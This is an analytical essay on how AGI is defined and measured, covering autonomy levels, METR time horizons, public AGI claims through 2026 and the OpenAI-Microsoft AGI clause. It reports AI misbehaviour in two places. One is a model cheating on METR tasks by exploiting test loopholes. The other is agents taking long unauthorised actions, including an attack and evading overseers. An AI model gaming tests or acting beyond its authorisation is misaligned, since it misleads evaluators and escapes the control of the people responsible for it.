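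These cases support the view that what a system is permitted to do alone can differ from what it is able to do alone. They are weaker evidence that the agents could work unsupervised, because Zheng and colleagues base the ratings on how the systems work, without success rates for unsupervised runs. They also limit each component's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because language models become unreliable over longer ones, so caution explains only part of the first agent's supervision. The scheme also handles simple devices poorly. It caps the least capable systems at A1, where a person starts every task, yet a thermostat can control a house's heating all winter without anyone's attention.

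### Measuring how much help a system needs

To place a system on an autonomy scale, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by to help. Testers first choose a target success rate and run the agent alone. If it falls short, they add the kind of help an approver gives, then a consultant's, and so on until it reaches the target. The least help it needs to do so determines its level.

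Suppose the target is to complete 80% of 100 tasks. The agent completes 65 alone, 72 when a user supplies passwords and approvals, and 85 when the user also gives feedback. That puts it at level 3, with the user as a consultant. If the target were 60%, the same agent would be at level 5. Two companies could therefore report different levels for equally good agents because they chose different targets, so a claim that a system works autonomously needs to state the success rate required.

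The procedure also mixes ability with permission, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep apart. An agent that stops because its developer told it to wait for approval fails the first round, just like an agent that is stuck. Anyone using the test to support a claim of AGI should first switch off these programmed stops. A confused helper could also make a good agent look dependent. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent.

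### t-AGI

Because measuring how much help a system gets is expensive, much of the evidence about autonomy is based on task length instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World, when GPT-4 was still a leading model, that the best AI systems were already general but were "still struggling with long-duration tasks". The AI researcher Richard Ngo had turned this idea into a definition in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them.

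A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage. A one-hour AGI would also have to do well at exam problems and short articles, and a one-month AGI at running a large project or founding a company. The time limit applies to the experts, so a machine that wrote a better article in ten seconds than they write in an hour would show one-hour ability.

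t-AGI has the advantage of replacing one threshold with a series of them, so two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may find that one has hour-long tasks in mind and the other year-long tasks. Its main assumption is that task length captures what machines still lack, which is plausible because long projects require planning, memory and the correction of earlier mistakes. But sorting letters for a year is easy, and a one-minute task can be beyond any machine. Ngo's definition allows for such exceptions by requiring success at *most* tasks of a given length, but this makes it hard to test, because someone has to decide what most cognitive tasks are.

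### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something similar on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa, West and colleagues described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025):

1. People with the relevant skills attempt the tasks, and METR uses the times of those who succeed to estimate how long each task takes a human.
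2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, usually several times each, and METR records how often they succeed.
3. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time for the task.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two readings give a b of about 1, so the formula reduces to h / (h + t). A 15-minute task then has a 60/75 chance of success, or 80%, and a four-hour task a 60/300 chance, or 20%. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person about 36 seconds.

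That last figure matters for autonomy. If an agent succeeds half the time and nobody is directing it, someone still has to check every result to find the failures. A 50% horizon is a good way to compare models, because the curve is easiest to estimate near the middle, but an employer who wants to leave a system alone should care more about the 80% horizon or something stricter. (The 99% figure is an extrapolation, and a few broken tasks in the set would be enough to spoil it.)

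| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high. Even so, the time horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In the January data, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other organisations put the doubling time at about four months.

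By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the models reliably. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it gives only a lower bound for Mythos Preview. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is beyond the longest tasks in the set, and there is little data for estimating it.

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, from June 2026, differ in how they score the runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lowest when those runs count as failures, highest when they count as successes, and in between when they are left out. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At a doubling time of three to four months, the choice of scoring method can shift the result by as much as 14 to 18 months of progress. METR doesn't consider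 any of the June figures robust.

For a definition based on work, failure is the best of the three scores for a program that tricks the test, because a client who asked for a working program didn't get one. But the low figure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without exploiting the loophole. Testers could find out by closing the loophole and running the tasks again.

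The 12 hours in a 12-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take METR's human testers, and the model may finish in a fraction of that time. The testers usually come to a task fresh, as the model does, while an employee who has worked on the same software for years might need only an hour. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in 12 hours. The tasks also have clear goals written in advance, so they test whether an agent can finish a job, and perhaps choose subgoals, but not whether it can decide which job is worth doing.

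A 12-hour time horizon is also not enough to make a system a 12-hour AGI. Ngo's definition requires the system to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, while METR requires it to complete half of a set of mainly technical tasks. Outside that set, longer tasks may not even be harder. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, success did not fall as projects got longer. A time horizon is good evidence of progress in software work but much weaker evidence of progress in other areas.

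### Open-ended work

Mustafa Suleyman's test gives a system several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million, without a list of subtasks. As he described it in 2023, the system would have to find a product to sell online, deal with manufacturers, and plan the marketing. A person could still open the bank account, sign contracts, and approve some steps. On Feng and colleagues' scale, that user is an approver, which is one level below full autonomy.

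Allowing signatures seems sensible. Feng and colleagues discuss AI companies' safety rules that treat earning money unaided as a warning sign, and they argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none. Luck is a larger problem, because a system that staked everything on a fair gamble with a tenfold payout would pass one time in ten. If a company ran 20 copies of that system and reported the best result, it would have an 88% chance of at least one pass. A fair test needs a fixed number of runs, all of them public. It also needs a human baseline, because most people who tried to make ten times their money in a few months would fail.

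AI companies have more evidence about research, since they can watch their own systems help build the next ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was below 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overrate work like their own, the true share is lower. A small bias could not explain so large a rise unless the bias also grew. An outside team could test for this by rating a sample of the same work.

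In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system does not choose its own goals, since "people still set our research priorities". It also often needs help to finish its tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. "Intern" is therefore a fair name. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

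Outside researchers have tested a harder version of the job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Rerunning one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

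This fits the companies' own accounts better than it seems to. The agents could carry out experiments, which is most of what an intern does, but fell short when they had to run a whole project. However, there were only two cases, and the judges had spent months on the same questions, so they knew the subject unusually well and may have preferred their own approach. A comparison group would make the results more informative. If capable human researchers given the same questions would also have been rejected half the time, two rejections in a row would happen a quarter of the time.

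None of this evidence shows a system improving without human engineers in the way Chojecki's gates require. A system that leads a quarter of the work on its successor still depends on people for the rest, and people approve its work. It could speed up progress a great deal without being autonomous in that sense.

### Independence that nobody asked for

During 2026, AI agents at more than one company carried out long series of actions that nobody had authorised. This behaviour looks like what an autonomy-based definition requires, because the agents kept going without direction and chose some of their own subgoals. It is evidence of autonomy but little evidence of broad ability, since a computer worm can also spread for months against everyone's wishes.

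Whether an unauthorised attack counts towards AGI depends on whether the definition requires a system to stay within its instructions. Morris and colleagues require this at their highest level of autonomy, where the AI acts in an aligned way without constant oversight and consults people when appropriate. By that standard, an unauthorised attack is a reason to give a system less autonomy, however skilful the attack was. Aguirre requires only that a system need no help or oversight, so one that evades its overseers could still qualify. He deliberately allows this because he wants the definition to cover dangerous systems as well as useful ones.

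Under a definition based on work, unwanted independence usually counts as a failure. A bookkeeper who broke into a supplier's computer to get a missing invoice would show initiative and planning, but would still be fired. A test that scored only the finished accounts would give full marks to a system that did the same, so testers should record separately whether the system finished without help and whether it stayed within its instructions.

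## How one system gets different verdicts

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, but hardly anyone calls it AGI. Some people have said that GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are AGI, and others have denied it. The table compares these three systems and GPT-5 against one demanding standard from each family of definitions.

| System | Task-based: matches skilled people at most work | Capability-based: full marks on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* | Autonomy-based: works for long periods without direction |
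|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Fails: superhuman, but only at predicting molecular structures | No measurement | No measurement |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Fails: DeepMind rated the language models of 2023 "Emerging", one level below "Competent" | Fails: 27% | 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Fails: 39% on GDPval | Fails: 57% | 50% time horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | No published comparison with professionals | No ten-ability profile; 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | No published time horizon |

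The last column gives readings instead of verdicts because no commonly used autonomy-based definition sets a minimum number of hours. Chojecki's scale does set numerical thresholds, but his experiments with it are synthetic.

The families of definitions don't contradict each other anywhere in the table, because every verdict is a fail and the other cells are readings or gaps. Anyone who called GPT-4 an AGI must have used a more lenient standard than these. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from how strict a definition is, whichever family it belongs to.

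The gaps that matter most are in Astra's row. A missing profile hardly matters for AlphaFold, which can't read questions. Astra can attempt most of what these definitions require, but nobody has published a result that would decide any of the three columns. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is strong evidence about one ability, learning unfamiliar games.

### Claims from 2023 to March 2026

In 2023, Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 wrote that it showed "sparks" of AGI. Their claim was capability-based because they used a definition that a group of psychologists had signed in 1994, in which intelligence includes reasoning, planning and learning from experience. They also called GPT-4 incomplete, which was fair, since it later scored zero for long-term memory storage. Aguilera Briones notes that people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as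 general intelligence.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in an essay that year and said AGI was already here. According to Musser, they argued this because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters language can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. This definition is task-based, but it requires only breadth and sets no minimum level of performance.

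People are a poor model for that argument, because some who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning in this way. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much data the models needed. He thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned more from it. That is close to Chollet's standard, and a longer list of things the models can do wouldn't answer Bach's objection.

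In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and Dave Danks argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation and basic literacy; expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. The four researchers hold that leading models meet the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because few people meet it.

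Chen and colleagues defend the tiers as the way we already judge general intelligence in people. Their definition is capability-based and uses performance as evidence. The weak point is inferring other abilities from a few impressive results. A teenager who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly remember last week's lesson, so nobody checks. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but couldn't store a new memory, so a machine's other abilities have to be tested too.

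Two published replies raise different objections. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. The difference matters because a system can have some general intelligence, as the sparks researchers thought GPT-4 did, without reaching whatever milestone "AGI" names. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in Nature, argue that good output doesn't show how a system produced it. Pigeons, for example, can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they have never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly.

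Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but people tended to hold back when the evidence was thin or mixed, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the input. A tester could score this difference under metacognition, so it doesn't require giving up on behavioural tests.

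Some of their other arguments are weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, and they count economic definitions as recent redefinitions. Yet Gubrud's 1997 paper, which contains the earliest known use of the phrase, was about machines replacing people in industrial and military jobs. Their history is a better account of the researchers around Goertzel and Legg than of the term itself.

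Jensen Huang's first well-known claim that AGI had been achieved came in March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Fridman proposed building a billion-dollar company as the test, and Huang observed that the company didn't have to last. According to R&D World, Huang accepted a version in which an agent makes an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars and then fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

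This definition combines a single task with a good deal of autonomy. It sets no success rate, so one lucky success among thousands of failures would satisfy it. Huang also did not point to any agent that had done it. Six months later, Gil Luria, an analyst interviewed in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), still called such a company "a hypothetical".

### The claims about Astra

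Greg Brockman did not define AGI when he welcomed the AGI era in September. Earlier in the year, he had told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AGI would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer while remaining jagged. If he meant the same thing in September, his claim was task-based, covered only computer work, and allowed for some odd weaknesses. A comparison between Astra and people on a wide sample of computer tasks would help test that claim, but the first column of the table has no such result.

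Huang's post, by contrast, is hard to match to any definition. Roytburg notes that it didn't mention his billion-dollar company. The Next Web (2026) adds that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang sold the chips and Crusoe built the data centre, so both men have an interest in the answer. That doesn't make their claim false, but it is a good reason to ask what test they used.

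Critics of Brockman and Huang also used different definitions. Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports, and pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra had matched *all* human cognitive abilities. He was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This test is much like Chollet's rule, and on a strict reading one such failure is enough to show that Astra is not AGI.

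Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the same magazine that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can say that Astra falls short either, so her premise implies that the question has no answer yet. Her claim that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem" is more convincing. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize said, more cautiously, that the evidence isn't there yet.

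The economist Basil Halperin would look for AGI in interest rates. He told Roytburg that if investors expected AI to raise growth by a percentage point, real interest rates should rise by roughly a point too, so if they expected the 5 or 10% growth that some AI executives talk about, the rise would be obvious. Rates have gone up since 2021, but by far less than that, and Astra barely moved them. Rates are useful evidence of what investors expect AI to do to the economy, but much weaker evidence of what Astra can do, since investors could think a system brilliant and still expect companies to take 20 years to use it.

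### Claims since October

In October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved his AGI forecast to 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he thought what was missing included continual learning from experience, better memory and more consistent reasoning. His definition is capability-based, and two of those gaps are close to the ones that *A Definition of AGI* found in GPT-5.

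The clearest public claim of the year came in November, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, asks whether a new Claude model is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". He says this standard leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most actual jobs.

He reached it by giving the model hard assignments and judging the results. He asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and drafted a newsletter on planned park and water projects, using public agendas from 201 local governments. He thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. He also thought a research paper it wrote was better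 than he expects from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because the model added another analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

Mollick's verdict is weak evidence compared with GDPval's blind comparisons, because it comes from one expert judging work he commissioned. But he specified the comparison group, the range of tasks and the exclusions before giving it, and a critic could repeat the exercise with other judges, which isn't possible with Huang's post.

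On November 20, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk's post named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Both could be right about the facts, because Musk was impressed by a proof while LeCun was asking for physical skill and quick learning.

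The proof weakens one argument from earlier in the year. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some problems stay open only because they are obscure, which is not true of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is much weaker evidence of autonomy, since a mathematician worked on it with Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that, for the month's results in general, people still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. It nevertheless concludes that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but does not specify which threshold.

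### Adding up results from different systems

In its September report, the AGI Society listed Astra's results on the tests that researchers had proposed, but it had no Astra results for some of them. The comparison table has only "prior GPT evidence" for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the system's own designers can't explain. The Society states that nobody has evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

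It also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems did. Days after the launch, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but no single system has both the mathematical ability of the internal model and the public release of Astra, so the proof shouldn't be cited as if Astra had generated it.

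Suppose a definition requires eight tasks out of ten. One model can do tasks 1 to 5 and another can do tasks 4 to 8. Together they cover eight tasks, but each can do only five. It is easy to pool results like this by accident, because companies give several models similar names and news reports write about "AI" in general. "Prior GPT evidence" is a mild case, since the label shows that the evidence comes from earlier models. GPT-4.5 won most of its Turing test games when it had a carefully written persona, but that result doesn't show how Astra would do.

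The same mistake can count against a system. Halperin supported his view that AGI has not arrived with a test in which GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, moved his old playlists from one music service to another. It finished the job, but he had to watch over it for three hours.

### The Marcus-Brundage test

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published their ten tasks in December 2024 as the terms of a bet. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. They grouped the tasks by how good a person would have to be:

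- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

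This task-based test specifies more of its conditions than most definitions do. It excludes physical tasks and leaves the verdict to a panel of judges. Each task may use about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but they can't count ten completely separate systems as one, which rules out the most extreme pooling.

The threshold of eight tasks is very high. The first two groups contain only six, so a system must also do at least two from the third to pass. An ordinary adult would manage about four. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, which is true if the list is a minimum requirement for AGI. But Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, not that a system with seven lacks it. Using the list to deny that Astra is AGI, as Marcus did in September,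 also requires that second claim, which wasn't part of the bet.

Roytburg adds to the confusion by presenting the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete. The list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which a well-educated adult could not be expected to do, and it came out ten months before *A Definition of AGI*, which set that standard.

*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. An unsigned summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, attributes to Marcus a count of one or two for Astra. The summary is weak evidence for that count, and Marcus would be scoring his own bet.

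The mathematical task looks closest to done. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But one proof doesn't settle the task, because a later clarification of the bet's terms requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that handles 95% of such papers would succeed on all 20 only about 36% of the time.

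### One claim under five families

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones published DAF-AGI, a procedure for judging definitions of AGI. It scores a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria: whether people could agree on a test based on it, whether it requires breadth, whether it takes a clear position on autonomy, whether it names a comparison group or another standard, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict and who may change the rules. He does not add up the scores, because a total would hide where definitions differ.

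He then took the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Family in DAF-AGI | Example | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance superiority | "Better than humans at most cognitive tasks" | Can pass, if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough |
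| Economic substitution | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence that systems replace workers |
| Capability ontology (a graded map of systems) | *Levels of AGI* | Fails: the models were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric parity | *A Definition of AGI* | Fails: the profile is jagged |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Chollet's definition | Fails: 24% was the best 2025 competition score on ARC-AGI-2 |

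The first three of these are wholly or mostly task-based, and the last two are capability-based. None is autonomy-based, because he treats autonomy as something every definition should take a position on.

Aguilera Briones acknowledges that he chose the definitions, wrote the criteria, did all the scoring and composed the claim himself, and that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. The claim also favors the first family of definitions. Outperforming people on "many tasks" is already a performance definition, so the claim is likely to meet that family's criteria.

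His central observation holds despite these problems, because a reader can check it without any scores. The claim and *A Definition of AGI* both compare a system with a "well-educated adult", but the claim only requires the system to beat that adult at some tasks, while the definition requires it to match the adult's whole range of abilities. Someone who hears the claim and thinks of the definition will believe that the system has passed a much harder test than it has.

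The last row of the table is the most out of date. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 is now above 90%, so the reason he gave for that failure no longer holds. The verdict may stay the same, since ARC Prize itself says that solving its puzzles isn't proof of AGI, but anyone who repeats the exercise with 2026 evidence will need a new argument for that row. No newer profile exists for the psychometric row.

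### Four awkward cases

Applying definitions of AGI to things other than machines shows what counts toward meeting them. An ordinary adult is the usual example of general intelligence, but would fail many task-based definitions, including DeepMind's "Competent AGI", and would probably lose points on *A Definition of AGI* too. Chollet's standard fits an ordinary adult best, because he based it on what ordinary people find easy.

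Defenders of the task-based standard can reply that they never meant to grade people. A company can copy a machine and put it to work in every office at once, so the useful comparison is with the whole workforce. This is a good reply, but it means they can no longer call the standard "human-level", because no human meets it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions the underlying assumption that all intelligences can be ranked on a single scale, with people at one point on it. If they can't, a system could remain far above people in some respects and below them in others, without ever passing through a human level.

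A person who can't form new memories is the hard case for capability-based definitions. Suppose a well-educated adult lost this ability at 40 but gets full marks for every other ability. She would score 90% under *A Definition of AGI*, which falls short of its standard for general intelligence. Yet most people who talked to her for an hour would think her obviously intelligent. If they are right, GPT-5's zero for memory storage can't by itself show that it lacks general intelligence.

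Defenders reply that her lost points reflect a real deficit, since she would struggle in any new job that lasted more than a day. They add that GPT-5 is not in her position. She has all 90 of the points outside memory storage and GPT-5 has 57, so GPT-5 would fail even if testers ignored its zero for memory storage. Both replies seem right, and they suggest that the definition's profile of scores is useful but its 100% threshold is awkward.

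A large company does well on nearly every task-based and autonomy-based definition. It can do accounts, translation, engineering and law better than almost any individual, and it pursues goals for decades without outside direction. Defenders of these definitions reply that the company's intelligence comes from the people in it. DeepMind's grid already accounts for this by placing services that pass tasks to human workers at Level 0, "No AI", however general they are.

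That reply stops working once software fills the jobs. Mollick's model had other agents criticise its drafts and check its facts, somewhat like a small organisation. Defenders can rule out a collection of narrow programs by requiring a single system, but then they have to say whether "single" means one set of weights, one product or one owner.

The last case is a machine that answers any question better than the best expert and does nothing else. It scores very highly on knowledge and reasoning. Under an autonomy-based definition it isn't AGI, which seems perverse if it has explained how to cure a disease. A critic can add that autonomy is trivial to supply, because a short program could turn the machine into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened.

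The defender's best answer is to test the machine and the short program together. If they can run a project for a month, the combination meets the definition. If they drift off course in the second week, the machine lacks something it needs despite its brilliant answers, perhaps the habit of noticing its own mistakes. Asking the machine more questions would not have shown either result.

### What more evidence could settle

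A disagreement is about facts if the two sides would agree once each accepted every measurement the other cites. In that case, researchers should take the measurements to settle it.

Several of these disputes pass that test. A ten-ability profile, a blind comparison with professionals and a time horizon would fill Astra's row in the table. A single trivial problem that defeats Astra would settle Walsh's argument in his favor, and a long, serious search that found none would settle it against him. The judges can rule on the Marcus-Brundage tasks. A full record of who suggested what would show how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's, and so whether the proof is any evidence about autonomy.

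Brockman and Hassabis both describe today's systems as uneven, but Brockman is willing to call an uneven system AGI, while Hassabis wants consistency first. Another benchmark would measure the unevenness more exactly, but it wouldn't settle their disagreement. Better answers alone wouldn't satisfy Quattrociocchi and colleagues, because they object to how the models arrive at their answers.

Some of these choices are about values. Rebecca Johnson asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence when it leaves out care, ethical judgement and responsibility. Test results can't answer that question. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart) finds incompatible values throughout the definitions of AGI. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared word creates an "illusion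 of consensus" among people with different aims. Aguilera Briones compares "AGI" to terms from art and politics that both describe and praise, and predicts that evidence alone won't end the argument.

That prediction is probably right about systems like Astra, but it may not always hold. People can agree that a pocket calculator isn't AGI without agreeing on a definition. Similarly, a system that did most jobs better than the people in them, scored full marks on every ability and ran for a year without help would satisfy nearly everyone quoted here, though LeCun might also require it to be able to drive.

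## Choosing a definition for a contract, a law or a forecast

A company that has tied its revenue to AGI needs a definition by a certain date, even though people can argue about Astra for years without settling on one. Forecasters need a definition that will still make sense when the forecast comes due, and legislators writing safety rules need one that applies before the harm happens.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

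Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology under the deal once OpenAI achieved AGI.

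The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the Charter's definition with "systems" usefully changed to "a system", so a collection of narrow programs would not count. It is otherwise as vague as the Charter's.

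OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology companies, told VentureBeat that it would normally be "unusual" for a board to make this decision, but that this board owed its duty to OpenAI's mission and not to investors. That is a fair defence of the board's motives, but the arrangement still let one party to the contract judge whether the other would lose its rights.

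Some Microsoft executives thought from the start that the clause was "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, but Microsoft signed because it was far behind in AI. OpenAI executives later discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. That argument would have been weak under the contract's wording, since programming is only a small part of the work people are paid for.

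### One hundred billion dollars

The companies added a financial test in 2023. Willison recounts that, according to documents OpenAI gave its investors, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Landymore calls this milestone "sufficient AGI" and puts the sum at about $92 billion. He adds that the systems only had to be judged capable of earning the money, even if OpenAI hadn't yet earned it.

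The lower figure appears to come from a Microsoft memo of January 2023 that was evidence in the Musk trial. According to California Insider, the memo set a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, rising by 20% a year from 2025 on top of inflation. If the AGI threshold followed that target, four increases would have taken it to about $191 billion before inflation. A system profitable enough to count as AGI in one year could then have fallen short a few years later without getting any worse.

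Accountants can add up the profits a system has earned, but whether it *could* earn $100 billion is a forecast, and the two companies could easily have disagreed about it. Profit is also a poor guide to general ability. A narrow program that designed very successful drugs might earn $100 billion, while three companies with equally capable general systems might compete until none of them earned much. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* points out that when the threshold became public, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

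The test made more sense as a repayment clause. Investors wanted their return before they lost access to the technology, and the threshold protected them. They could have had the same protection without calling the threshold AGI.

### The expert panel

In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. The table shows what a verified declaration would have changed under the terms Microsoft (2025) published.

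| Right or payment | Effect of a verified declaration |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | Would end |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Would end |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Would end, if they had not already expired in 2030 |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Would continue through 2032, even for models built after AGI |

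OpenAI therefore still had money to gain from declaring AGI. The panel could reject a declaration, but under the published terms it could not act until OpenAI made one. In return for accepting the panel, OpenAI got Microsoft's support for its conversion into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft got the longer rights in the table's last row and permission to pursue AGI independently.

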